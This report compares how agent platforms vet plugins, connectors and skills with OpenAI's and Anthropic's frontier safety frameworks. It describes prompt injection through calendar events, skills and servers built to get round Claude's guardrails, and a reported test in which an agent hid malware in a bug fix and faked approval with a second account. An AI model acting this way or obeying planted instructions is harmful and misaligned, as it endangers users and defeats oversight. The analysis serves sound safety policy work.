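# Why agent platforms vet for security and content harms and not for catastrophic capabilities

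## Agents, their extensions and two kinds of safety rule

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, whereas a plain chatbot only answers in text. A model on its own can draft a meeting agenda but cannot open anyone's calendar. The software around the model, called its scaffold, gives it tools, memory and a procedure for working through the task. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe the result as a loop in which the model plans a step, the scaffold carries it out, and the outcome goes back to the model, which plans the next step.

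Third parties supply many of the tools as add-ons, variously called plugins, connectors, MCP servers or skills. This report calls them all extensions. Users mostly find extensions through an agent platform, meaning a service that lists, distributes or runs extensions or agents made by others. OpenAI has a plugin directory for ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, Anthropic has a connector directory for its assistant Claude, and ClawHub is a public marketplace for skills. Platforms like these publish rules for what they accept, mostly about data handling, malware, honest descriptions and prohibited content. The companies that develop the most capable models also publish safety frameworks, which cover biological and chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic publish both kinds of document, which cover mostly different subjects. Whether that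 is a problem depends on how an agent reaches an extension and who can intervene along the way.

### One request, from the user to the extension and back

Suppose an office worker asks Claude to find an hour on Thursday when two colleagues are free and to book a meeting room. The office keeps a shared Google calendar for each room, and the worker has connected Claude to Google Calendar. Anthropic's directory page for that connector, *Google Calendar*, lists nine tools, including one that suggests a time and one that creates an event.

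Some decisions about Claude's access come before the worker's request. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, the worker signs in to Google directly, and Claude gets only the access that account already has. On an employer's Team or Enterprise plan, an owner must first switch the connector on.

Connectors generally use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to software. The application in which the worker types, called the host, requests a list of tools from the program that offers them, called an MCP server. For each tool, the server returns a name, a schema specifying the tool's inputs, and usually a description in plain language. The host passes this text to the model along with the worker's message.

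The model then outputs a structured request containing the name of the time-suggesting tool and its inputs, which are Thursday, three people and sixty minutes. Nothing has happened in the calendar yet, because the model "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. The host sends the request to the server, and the server's code queries the calendar and returns an answer, say two o'clock. The host adds this answer to the conversation, and the model outputs a second request, this time to create an event in the room's calendar. The host normally stops here and asks the worker to approve. If the worker has chosen Auto mode, the action can go ahead without asking, unless an automated check flags it as risky or the employer requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. After approval, the server creates the event and the model tells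 the worker that the room is booked.

The model receives only the tool's schema and result, not the server's code, so it has no direct way to detect that the booking tool also copies the guest list to a stranger. In the Model Context Protocol's architecture, the host keeps the full conversation, and a server should receive only the information it needs, with no access to other servers. The server therefore has no way to determine what the meeting is for.

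| Party | Who it is in this example | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Anthropic, which trained Claude | Which requests the model carries out and which it refuses |
| Host | The Claude application | Which servers connect, what each receives, when the user must approve |
| Extension author | Whoever runs the calendar server | The tools, their descriptions and the code behind them |
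| Platform | Anthropic's connector directory | Whether the extension gets a listing and keeps it |
| User | The worker and the employer's administrators | Whether to connect the extension, with which account, and what to approve |

Anthropic fills three of these five roles, which makes this case simpler than many. A skill from a public marketplace may run on a model whose developer has no dealings with that marketplace. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters and run it, the user may also control the host and the model, without the developer's supervision.

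The model layer consists of the controls that a model's developer or hosting company applies to the model, such as training it to refuse certain requests or screening its inputs and outputs. The platform layer consists of the controls that a platform applies to the extensions it lists, which are review, scanning and removal. Neither layer gives complete control over what an extension does. Anthropic warns on the calendar connector's page that it does not control which tools developers offer and cannot verify that the tools won't change.

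### MCP servers and skills

An MCP server can run on the user's own machine or remotely. Authors who run their servers remotely can change what those servers do without sending anyone a new version. OpenAI's *Plugin architecture* presents this as an advantage for developers, but it also means that a reviewer's test results may not hold after the day of the test.

A skill is much simpler. It is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts. Anthropic devised the format and released it as an open standard. According to Agent Skills, the standard's website, an agent loads a skill in three stages. When the agent starts, it loads only the name and description of each skill. When a task matches a description, it reads the full instructions in a file named SKILL.md. It then follows them, running scripts or opening other files as needed. A room-booking skill might be half a page listing which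 rooms have a projector and how early to book them. It would need a calendar tool from elsewhere, so OpenAI lets a plugin contain skills, an MCP server, or both.

Installing a skill means copying its folder to where the agent looks for skills. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, point out that the skill then works with whatever the agent's session already has, including its files, network access and stored passwords. The skill gets no privileges of its own, but it can direct an agent that has them. A skill's author can list tools in its header, but in at least one major agent the list only removes confirmation prompts for those tools and leaves every other tool available.

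A platform can read a skill from end to end, though a script in the skill may download more code later. The platform can test a remote server but may never see its code. The model reads a skill's instructions as text, so it has a chance to refuse them, but it has no such chance with the code behind a server's tools.

### Three ways an extension can be involved in harm

The most familiar danger is an attack on the user. A malicious extension is built to harm the person who installs it, for example by stealing passwords, and its developer can lie about what it does. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) note that a server can label a tool as read-only and delete the user's files anyway. A legitimate extension can also carry someone else's attack. Researchers have shown this with a calendar. An attacker writes instructions into the description of an event, and the agent reads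 the event through a calendar server. The model cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from other text it reads, so it acts on the attacker's instructions with a tool that runs code on the user's computer. The maintainers borrow the programmer Simon Willison's analysis of data theft, which says the danger appears when one agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a means of sending information out. Each of these may come from a different extension, so the maintainers treat risk as a property of the session and not of any one server.

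In misuse, the user does the harm. A harmful extension is one whose intended use breaks AI usage policies, so the person who installs it may harm others. An extension for writing fraudulent letters, for example, might steal nothing from its user, contain no malware and have an accurate description. A scanner that looks for extensions that deceive or attack their users would not flag it. Public marketplaces contain skills of this kind.

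An extension can also give the combined system an ability that the model lacked. The calendar connector is a harmless example, since Claude could not book a room without it. Reid and colleagues distinguish software that expands the actions a model can take from software that improves its performance, such as memory and planning modules. An MCP server typically adds actions. A skill's instructions are more like the second kind, although its scripts can add actions too. OpenAI's definitions of catastrophic capabilities in its own models already mention equipment. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reproduces these definitions in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). One way for a model to reach OpenAI's highest biological danger level is to be able to be "connected to tools and equipment" and then complete the whole engineering or synthesis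 of a biological threat without human help.

Misuse and added ability often occur together, because a dangerous ability usually causes harm only when someone wants to use it. They are still worth distinguishing, because a harmful extension can add nothing the model could not already do, and a respectable laboratory tool can greatly extend what the model can do without having any harmful purpose.

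Security researchers and safety researchers use the word "capability" differently. Pandey and colleagues examined 6,309 skill listings from two marketplaces and recorded malicious intent separately from what each skill could do on a computer. About one listing in twenty was rated malicious or suspicious. Half showed evidence of being able to run system commands, and 13 per cent showed evidence of being able to reach passwords or other credentials. Security researchers call this kind of access a capability. Safety researchers use "catastrophic capability" to mean an ability that could contribute to mass casualties or comparable damage, such as real help with biological weapons. A skill could have every kind of access that Pandey and colleagues counted without helping anyone develop such a weapon.

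### Vetting and frontier safety frameworks

Vetting means the checks a platform makes before or after it lists an extension, such as scanning it automatically or trying its tools on a demonstration account. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines*, which are fairly typical, require developers to verify their identity, collect as little data as possible, describe each tool accurately and follow OpenAI's usage policies, its rules on what people may use its models for. The usage policies extend vetting to misuse, but much of the rest protects the person who installs the plugin. Platforms cannot rely heavily on what developers declare. Of the 6,061 listings with a readable header in Pandey and colleagues' sample, only 770 declared any tools, and 59 per cent of those understated what the skill could do. Pandey and colleagues want marketplaces to examine what a skill can do as well as whether it is malicious.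 That would be a real improvement, though by "can do" they still mean access to files, networks and credentials.

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk from its most capable models. The first appeared in late 2023, and METR counted twelve by December 2025. Their scope is deliberately narrow. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, reserves them for risks with four features: the model adds danger beyond existing tools such as search engines, the harm could be severe and large in scale, there is a credible path to it, and it could arrive suddenly or be impossible to reverse. The Forum defines severe harm as serious harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability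 at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or make a new decision about risk. If tests show that a model has reached a threshold, the developer must show that its safeguards are adequate before releasing the model or, in some cases, training it further.

These tests do take extensions into account, at least in principle. Developers try to bring out a model's full ability, which they call elicitation. Microsoft's framework, as METR quotes it, provides for connecting the model to the "tools and plugins" that will make it perform best. OpenAI tests with the best scaffolds available and treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model may later do. When the company announced in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework, *Path to Astra* described what the model could do "with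 the right tools and access". The frameworks keep changing. In May, OpenAI (2026) added a separate document to meet Californian and European requirements while keeping the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. By August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

### When a difference is a gap

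Vetting is mainly meant to protect users from attacks, while frameworks cover severe cases of misuse and added ability. Because the two have different purposes, a plugin checklist that omits biological weapons does not necessarily leave a gap. If the model refuses to help with a weapon whatever extensions the user has installed, a second check at the directory may add paperwork without improving safety.

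A gap exists only where a severe harm could pass both layers and a platform check could have stopped it. The Forum's scale is a reasonable guide to what counts as severe. A calendar connector that steals one office's guest lists is a vetting failure that hurts the office, but the harm is far below that level. A skill with instructions for growing a pathogen might get past a marketplace with lax vetting, but if the model won't follow the instructions, the model layer has stopped the harm.

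The last condition is the easiest to forget. Suppose someone removes the refusals from an open-weight model and runs the pathogen skill on it. Both layers have failed, and the harm could be severe. But a skill is a folder of text, and if the same text is available elsewhere, a marketplace that rejects it delays the user by only a few minutes. A gap is more likely with extensions that supply something hard to get by other means, such as access to specialised equipment through a remote server, and that are used in steps that don't individually trigger the model's refusals. Even then, a reviewer would need to recognise the danger from what the platform can see.

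## OpenAI: plugin guidelines beside the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI writes both the rules for which plugins enter its directory and the rules for when its own models need stronger safeguards, so the differences between them can't come from two organisations disagreeing about what is dangerous. It is more useful to compare what each set of rules requires developers, reviewers and testers to do.

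### What a plugin has to satisfy

Many of OpenAI's plugin guidelines would suit any app store. A plugin must work reliably and do something useful that ChatGPT and Codex can't already do. OpenAI rejects trial and demo versions. A plugin must also suit a general audience, including users aged 13 to 17, and may not target children under 13. OpenAI won't allow plugins for adults until it has suitable age checks.

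OpenAI is stricter about data. A developer may collect only the minimum the plugin needs, and must publish a privacy policy stating what the plugin collects, why, who receives it and how long it is kept. Developers may not collect "restricted data", which consists of payment card details, protected health information, government identifiers such as social security numbers, and credentials such as passwords and API keys. A tool may not request or try to reconstruct the full conversation, or ask for GPS coordinates.

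The model chooses tools by reading their descriptions, so a false description misleads the model as well as the user. Each description must match what the tool does, including side effects, and may not steer the model away from rival plugins. Each tool also has three true-or-false labels, called annotations, which record whether it only reads data, whether it can do something destructive or irreversible, and whether it reaches the open internet or other open-ended destinations. For instance, a tool that sends emails isn't read-only, and it counts as destructive if nobody can unsend the message. ChatGPT's safeguards use these labels, so a wrong one could let a risky action through more easily.

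Developers must also list every operation as a separate tool. They may not submit a general-purpose tool that looks up and runs operations reviewers never saw, and a tool may not tell the model to call another plugin to finish its work. The full list of what a plugin claims to offer could help reviewers spot dangerous capabilities. But each list covers only one plugin, and a user can combine several in one conversation.

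Developers must verify their identity as individuals or businesses. The guidelines cover skills in only a few lines at the end. OpenAI scans skills automatically, and they must comply with its security, privacy and usage policies.

### Where weapons appear

The guidelines mention firearms, ammunition, explosives and bomb-making materials only in the commerce section, in a list of goods that plugins may not sell, promote, facilitate or "meaningfully enable". The list also includes vapes, pepper spray, counterfeit products, ivory, malware and ransomware, but not pathogens or nerve agents. It is essentially about retail, which makes sense given that OpenAI currently lets plugins sell only physical goods.

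The guidelines cover weapons development only through one sentence, which forbids plugins to engage in or facilitate anything that the usage policies prohibit. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit using its services for "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE" (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons). They also prohibit damaging or breaking into systems and property that belong to someone else, which rules out malicious hacking.

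A plugin built to help someone make a biological weapon therefore breaks OpenAI's rules.

AI that automates AI research is different, because the usage policies contain no general ban on it. The closest rule bans using OpenAI's models or their outputs to train substitutes for those models. OpenAI justifies this rule by saying that such training can pass on a model's capabilities without its safeguards. Within that limit, users may do research, develop software and evaluate models. A plugin that runs machine-learning experiments would usually be acceptable, and rightly so. The work is legitimate, and the worry is that research could speed up until human oversight can't keep pace, which a reviewer could hardly judge from one plugin.

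### A prohibition and a test

A prohibition may be enough for an honest developer, but someone with a harmful plugin will ignore it. Any protection against that person has to come from a test, which a reviewer or a program performs on the plugin and which can keep the plugin out if it fails.

According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, the developer of a plugin with an MCP server writes and supplies eight test cases, along with a video walkthrough and, if users have to sign in, a demonstration account. The plugin should act in five of the test cases and not in the other three, the negative cases. OpenAI illustrates these with an imaginary notes plugin, which should not transfer $100, delete all the user's notes or open a workspace that the user can't access. OpenAI does not require a negative case about dangerous use.

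| Rule | Check that OpenAI describes |
|---|---|
| Developers publish under their own identity | Verification before submission, and rejection of unverified names |
| Tools work as promised | Reviewers connect to the server and run the test cases |
| The privacy policy covers the data a tool returns | Rejection if a tool returns undisclosed personal data |
| Annotations match behaviour | Automated review, with a right of appeal |
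| Skills comply with security, privacy and usage policies | An automated scan, whose criteria OpenAI does not publish |
| No help with weapons development or cyberattack | The developer's policy attestations, and scans or manual reviews that OpenAI "may" perform |

OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* also list the common reasons for rejection: reviewers can't connect to the server, a test case fails, a tool returns personal data that the privacy policy omits, or an annotation is wrong. None of these concerns dangerous capability. That is fairly weak evidence that reviewers don't check for it, because weapons plugins would be too rare to appear in a list of common reasons even if reviewers rejected every one.

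Reviewers have the authority to reject such a plugin. The scans and manual reviews are meant to find conflicts with OpenAI's policies in general, and the scan of skills could well flag a protocol for growing a pathogen. OpenAI has a decent reason to keep the scan's criteria private, since publishing them would help people evade it. But outsiders can't tell whether anyone checks plugins for biological danger, or whether the people checking would recognise it.

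OpenAI commits to even less in its contract with users. The *Service terms* (2026) say that the company "may (but will have no obligation to)" review third-party applications, and that the apps that connect to them are "not developed or verified by OpenAI". This wording is probably meant to limit liability more than to describe what happens, since the submission pages say that every plugin goes through review before publication.

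After publication, OpenAI scans each MCP server daily. New tools stay unavailable until they pass automated checks, and if a developer changes a tool's description, the old one remains until the new one passes. These checks cover what the server declares about its tools. OpenAI keeps no copy of the code behind them, so a tool could start returning something much more dangerous while its description stayed the same, and comparing descriptions would not reveal the change.

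The usage policies also apply to users, so OpenAI could stop the user of a harmful plugin even if a reviewer had missed the plugin. *Our commitment to community safety* describes how OpenAI detects people who try to use its tools to plan or carry out violence, and revokes their access. This enforcement depends on what the user does in OpenAI's own products, so it belongs to the model layer.

### What the Preparedness Framework tracks

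OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) identifies harms first and then derives tests from them. Version 2, from April 2025, is still the published text, although OpenAI was already rewriting it in August. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* shows that in late September it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices.

In version 2, harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. That is well above the tens of billions in the Frontier Model Forum's definition. OpenAI notes that its other safety measures deal with many harms below this level. It tracks a capability under the framework only if the resulting risk meets all five of these criteria:

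- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could reach the scale just described.
- **Net new:** without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the outcome with existing tools, such as those available in 2021. An old kind of harm can count as new if AI changes its scale, its cost or who can cause it.
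- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm immediately, or no feasible measure can stop it from following.

Three categories currently qualify. Each has a High threshold, for models that significantly increase an existing risk, and a Critical threshold, for models that could create a new kind of threat.

| Tracked category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | The model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | The model enables an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or can carry out the whole engineering or synthesis of a biological threat when connected to tools and equipment |
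| Cybersecurity | The model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | "A tool-augmented model" finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
| AI self-improvement | The model is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to 2024 | The model fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

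A model that reaches High in biology or cybersecurity needs safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it outside the company. A model that reaches High in self-improvement needs only tighter security. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, and the framework provides for halting development until OpenAI has specified those safeguards. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity in September.

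Nuclear and radiological weapons are not a tracked category in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI moved them to a list of areas for further research, reasoning that much of the necessary knowledge is classified and that fissile material is very hard to get. So the usage policies, and through them the plugin guidelines, prohibit help with weapons for which OpenAI does not formally track its models' capabilities. OpenAI does evaluate whether its models refuse high-risk requests about building weapons.

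The framework requires automated evaluations of every covered model before release. For the tracked categories, OpenAI runs them on a version that almost never refuses, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model. The biological evaluations cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release, and test whether the model can use tools to order precursor materials online. An internal Safety Advisory Group receives the results and can ask for deeper work, such as laboratory studies by outsiders. If a model has crossed a threshold, the group also reviews a report on the planned safeguards and how well they work.

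These tests leave room for judgement, since a score alone doesn't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, if necessary without the advisory group, and the board can reverse it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique of version 2, concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because it leaves open how much assurance OpenAI needs. It also points out that the framework contains little about the evaluations themselves. Both complaints are fair, but somebody still has to run the evaluations and write up the results before each major release, whereas OpenAI has published no comparable procedure for finding dangerous capabilities in plugins.

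### A password leak and a laboratory tool

If a plugin for organising notes also sent its users' passwords to a criminal, that would not be a tracked risk under the Preparedness Framework. The harm isn't net new, because thieves were stealing passwords in bulk long before 2021, and users can change their passwords once they find out. A very popular plugin could do enormous damage, but even a bad leak would be unlikely to reach the framework's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars. There is also no model capability to measure, because the plugin's own code steals the passwords.

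The plugin guidelines, on the other hand, forbid this in several ways. They classify passwords as restricted data, ban hidden side effects, and prohibit tool descriptions that seek secrets. An OpenAI reviewer running the test cases might well notice if a tool returned a password in its answer, but if the server quietly passed the password on to someone else, the answer would look normal. Testing can therefore only partly enforce the complete prohibition, but everyone agrees that this kind of harm is the directory's responsibility.

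Suppose a biotechnology company submits an MCP server built around its protein-design software. The user describes what a protein should do, and the server returns DNA sequences that encode it, with a laboratory protocol for making it. Most users want better enzymes for detergents or medicines, but a few might want a toxin.

This plugin could honestly pass every check in the guidelines. It has a verified developer, an accurate description and little need for personal data. Its annotations would correctly label it read-only and non-destructive, because OpenAI counts computation as read-only if it changes nothing outside the tool, and a read-only tool is not destructive. These labels describe what the tool does to the user's accounts and files, and don't cover what someone might later do with the DNA sequence.

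The usage policies would forbid a customer from using the plugin to design a weapon. Whether they forbid the plugin itself depends on how broadly a reviewer reads "facilitate". A reading broad enough to forbid the plugin would also exclude most serious biology software, so a reviewer would probably approve it.

The framework's criteria apply to a model's capabilities, not to plugins, but OpenAI can apply them to the model and the software together. There is a plausible path to severe harm, and nobody can recall a pathogen once it has spread. OpenAI could measure the effect by testing the model with and without the software. The requirement that the risk be net new is harder to meet. If anyone could use the same software on a website in 2021, the plugin adds little for experts. The new danger would be a model that operates the software for people who couldn't use it themselves. Because that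 skill belongs to the model, OpenAI can test for it before any particular plugin exists.

This is a good argument for handling biological danger at the model. If the model is already treated as High, OpenAI's refusals, monitoring and access limits still apply when a user calls the protein-design plugin. The argument is weaker when the software is new or does something that no tool in OpenAI's tests could do. OpenAI must test new frontier models, agentic systems that substantially advance the frontier, and significant changes to how it offers an existing model, such as "significant new features". Opening a plugin directory might count as such a change, but adding one more plugin from an outside company hardly would. OpenAI also commits to watching for new ways of getting more capability from its models and to reassessing its evaluations "as needed". If the plugin appeared a month after the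 model's release, someone would have to decide that it warranted a reassessment.

Under the framework, OpenAI can reserve a dangerous capability for trusted users and check who they are, but the plugin guidelines describe nothing similar. A reviewer who thought the protein-design plugin was fine for a university laboratory but worrying for everyone else would apparently have to either reject it or accept it for a general audience that includes teenagers.

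### What the two frameworks contain about plugins

The Preparedness Framework never uses the word "plugin". It does mention tools that a model can call, both in the Critical thresholds for biology and cybersecurity and in the example of a biological evaluation. It also lists limiting a model's access to tools among the suggested safeguards against a model that acts against its developer's intentions. It mentions third parties as independent evaluators, security auditors and suppliers. OpenAI commits to "continuous vetting" of suppliers and software libraries, but only to protect its own systems.

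OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it added in May for Californian and European law, doesn't mention plugins either, and it mentions third parties only as evaluators. Its bar for severe harm is much lower than the Preparedness Framework's, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A leak of passwords from a popular plugin might conceivably cost that much, but it wouldn't fit the definition easily. The definition covers harm to which the model materially contributes, and in the notes example the plugin's own code does the stealing. The highest risk tiers for biology and cybersecurity repeat the Preparedness Framework's Critical thresholds almost word for word, including the references to tools.

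One provision comes close to covering plugins. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI commits to reassessing a model and updating its safety report if the model's "use or integrations into OpenAI's systems" materially increase risk. On a generous reading, a laboratory plugin in ChatGPT is such an integration. But the provision would work only if the plugin's reviewers alerted the people who assess the model, and OpenAI's published submission rules don't describe any such referral. The guidelines mention escalation for only one feature, a web page embedded in the plugin's interface.

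## Anthropic: directory policy beside the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic separates its rules for extensions from its framework for catastrophic risk, much as OpenAI does. But Anthropic publishes more about how it reviews submissions, and one of its directory rules ties extensions to the model's safeguards.

### What the directory policy forbids

Anthropic's Software Directory Policy applies to MCP servers, skills, plugins and other software that users find through Claude's directories. It bans software that violates Anthropic's usage policy or helps anyone violate it. The ban would cover an extension built to help make a biological weapon, but here too a dishonest developer can ignore it unless somebody tests for violations.

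The next rule, which is more unusual, is that software must not "evade or enable users to circumvent Claude's safety guardrails". The rule also covers Claude's system instructions and its sandboxes, the isolated environments in which it runs code. A skill would break this rule if its instructions stated that the user is a licensed biosafety officer and that warnings about pathogens don't apply. An MCP server would probably break it too if it sent questions that Claude refuses to an unprotected open-weight model and returned the answers.

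Some other rules make this one easier to enforce. Skills and servers may not contain hidden, obfuscated or encoded instructions, so a reviewer can at least read what Claude will read. They may not direct Claude to fetch instructions about its behaviour from an outside source, which a developer could rewrite after the review. They may not push Claude into calling tools that the user didn't ask for.

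An extension may collect only the data it needs to do its job, and it may not collect extra conversation data, even for logs. It may not query Claude's memory, the chat history or the user's uploaded files.

Anthropic also excludes some software because of what it does, however honest the developer is. Without written permission, an extension may not transfer money or cryptocurrency, carry advertising, or generate images, video or audio with AI models. Even a reputable bank would need permission for a payment tool. Anthropic makes an exception for design tools that produce things like diagrams and logos, as long as standalone image generation isn't their main service. So Anthropic is already willing to exclude "Software with certain capabilities" and to make exceptions for particular developers. It could add the ordering of synthetic DNA to the list, which currently covers only money, media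 and advertising.

### From submission to listing

Suppose the biotechnology company submits its protein-design server to Anthropic. Someone at the company with a paid Claude plan uses Anthropic's developer portal and confirms that they have tried every one of the server's tools in Claude. The company must also supply at least three working examples. These only need to demonstrate the core functions, whereas OpenAI wants some test cases in which a plugin should not act.

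Anthropic then scans the server automatically for policy compliance and, by default, lists it as a Community connector. Some connectors later go through a slower Verified review, in which reviewers test whether each tool works. An automated process selects connectors for this review, and the stated criterion is that they are highly useful to Claude users.

Human reviewers therefore focus on useful connectors, which are not necessarily the risky ones. The protein-design server might reach Verified review if enough biologists liked it, but under the published criterion its subject matter alone would not qualify it. In that review, each tool has to return a successful response to a valid request. A reviewer might ask for a better detergent enzyme, receive a plausible sequence and pass the tool without learning what the server returns to someone who wants a toxin.

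Anthropic tells users of the directory, "Verification isn't a security audit." The Verified label is a signal of quality, and a connector's tools run the same way whether it is Community or Verified. Claude can suggest any connector in the directory during a conversation, including Community connectors that Anthropic's staff may never have tried.

Anthropic has published two lists of reasons for rejection, neither with a date. The older one still refers to the predecessor of the Software Directory Policy. In it, Anthropic attributes 30 per cent of rejections to missing tool annotations and warns developers of local connectors that a missing privacy policy means immediate rejection. The current checklist is longer. These are some of the things that fail:

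- one tool that both reads and changes data, even if its description explains the difference
- a tool that accepts free-form requests to another service without naming that service
- a description that doesn't match what the tool does, or that tries to override Claude's system instructions
- an error message such as "Bad Request" with no further detail
- a server that calls someone else's service without a legitimate arrangement to do so

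Most of these are about whether Claude can use a tool correctly and whether users can tell what it will do. The ban on overriding system instructions is closest to the guardrail rule. An automated scan can plausibly catch crude violations because the offending text is in the description. The scan would have much more trouble detecting a server that forwards questions to an unprotected model, since the forwarding happens in code that Anthropic may never see.

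The last item on the list also depends partly on trust. Developers must verify that they own or control the services their software connects to, but Anthropic doesn't require technical proof that they own the domain. The MCP Registry, a separate public list of servers, does require that proof.

### Which customers get malware scanning

Anthropic offers another check, only on Enterprise plans, for skills and plugins that staff upload from outside. According to Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*, Claude reads the contents, looks for signs of malicious behaviour and returns a pass, a warning or a fail. A fail blocks the skill unless someone with the right permission overrides it. The scan is on by default for organisations that had not chosen a setting before 2 October 2026.

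Even on those plans, the scan leaves out MCP servers, skills the organisation already had, and organisations with certain data arrangements, such as zero data retention. It also doesn't cover skills that developers upload through Anthropic's API, according to the company's *Skills for enterprise*. Anthropic's *Use skills in Claude* lists skills as available on every plan, including the free one.

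Priscilla Li, in Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026), objects that a ten-person company would have to pay for 20 seats, the Enterprise minimum, to get the scan, while Microsoft scans every VS Code extension for free. Her complaint about malicious extensions is fair, and extending the scan to everyone would protect more people from stolen passwords. It would not address the protein-design server, though, because Anthropic describes the scan as looking for one kind of risk, software built to misuse the access it gets.

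The scan does look for one sign relevant to the guardrail rule, which is instructions that tamper with Claude's safeguards. This helps an employer whose staff unknowingly install a skill containing such instructions. But someone who wants to get past the safeguards can upload the skill to a personal account, where this scan doesn't run.

### What the Responsible Scaling Policy measures

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. That version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. A rewrite in February 2026 separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic now says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. The current version,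 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July.

The Responsible Scaling Policy covers the most extreme harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It sets four thresholds and requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing how much risk remains after its safeguards. The second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, is 186 pages long. The ratings below come secondhand from ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

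| Threshold | What would cross it | Rating in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | A model significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential | Worse than before, but no higher than low |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | A well-funded team can use a model in place of the few specialists who could develop a new weapon, with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse | Low, with substantial uncertainty |
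| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | A model that people rely on heavily, with extensive access to sensitive assets, could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Low, up from very low |
| Automated research and development | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or automation plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress | Low |

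Cyberattacks have no threshold of their own. Anthropic deals with them in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, according to its *Voluntary Commitments*. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi finds the omission odd and argues that Anthropic needs to deal with cyber risk in practice even if it isn't catastrophic enough on its own.

The planned safeguards against chemical and biological weapons are at the model layer. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs, and grants exemptions to trusted users. It also pays outsiders to find ways around the classifiers. The recommendations for the industry mention third-party applications, but as something a developer should control on its own systems to prevent theft of its models.

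The misalignment threshold is different because it depends on access as well as ability. A model could move towards it without becoming more capable if more organisations used extensions to connect it to more of their systems. Anthropic expects this danger to arise first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors, and perhaps later in governments. A public directory of calendar and sales tools has little to do with either setting, though the same kind of connector could link Claude to a ministry's records.

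Adding an extension doesn't trigger a new assessment. Anthropic must publish an extra analysis between Risk Reports when it releases a significantly more capable model, or when it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. If the protein-design server joined the directory in September, the next regular report would be the natural place to consider it. The report could do so because Risk Reports cover Anthropic's "models and actions" and any other factor material to the analysis, and running a directory is an action.

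### Third-party software in the August report

According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the August report assesses three kinds of threat: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The report does not treat third-party extensions as a separate threat model, but two of its passages are relevant to outside software.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5 and other models with their normal safeguards removed and with internet access. In ten of 122 runs of one challenge, a model acted against real targets. In the worst case, the agent hid malware in a genuine bug fix that it proposed to an open-source project, then used a second account to make it look as if someone else had approved the change. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating mainly because of these tests, according to ai.rud.is.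 An agent that can do this could presumably also write a malicious extension and submit it to a marketplace, so directories may have to vet the work of models as well as of people.

The other passage is about an agent that has broad internet access and that Anthropic has exempted from its biological classifiers. An attacker hijacks the agent with planted instructions, as in the attack through a calendar server, and uses it for work towards a biological weapon. Anthropic considers this extremely unlikely to give an attacker meaningful help. It argues that anyone who could reliably hijack exempted agents could more easily and profitably use them for free computing on ordinary tasks, and that no significant scheme of that kind is known to have succeeded.

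That is reasonable evidence against large-scale hijacking, but weaker evidence against hijacking by a patient attacker who needs only one agent in one laboratory and doesn't want free computing. Even that attacker would probably need to keep control for a long time, because Anthropic believes real help with a biological weapon takes weeks of repeated interaction.

### What the guardrail rule is for

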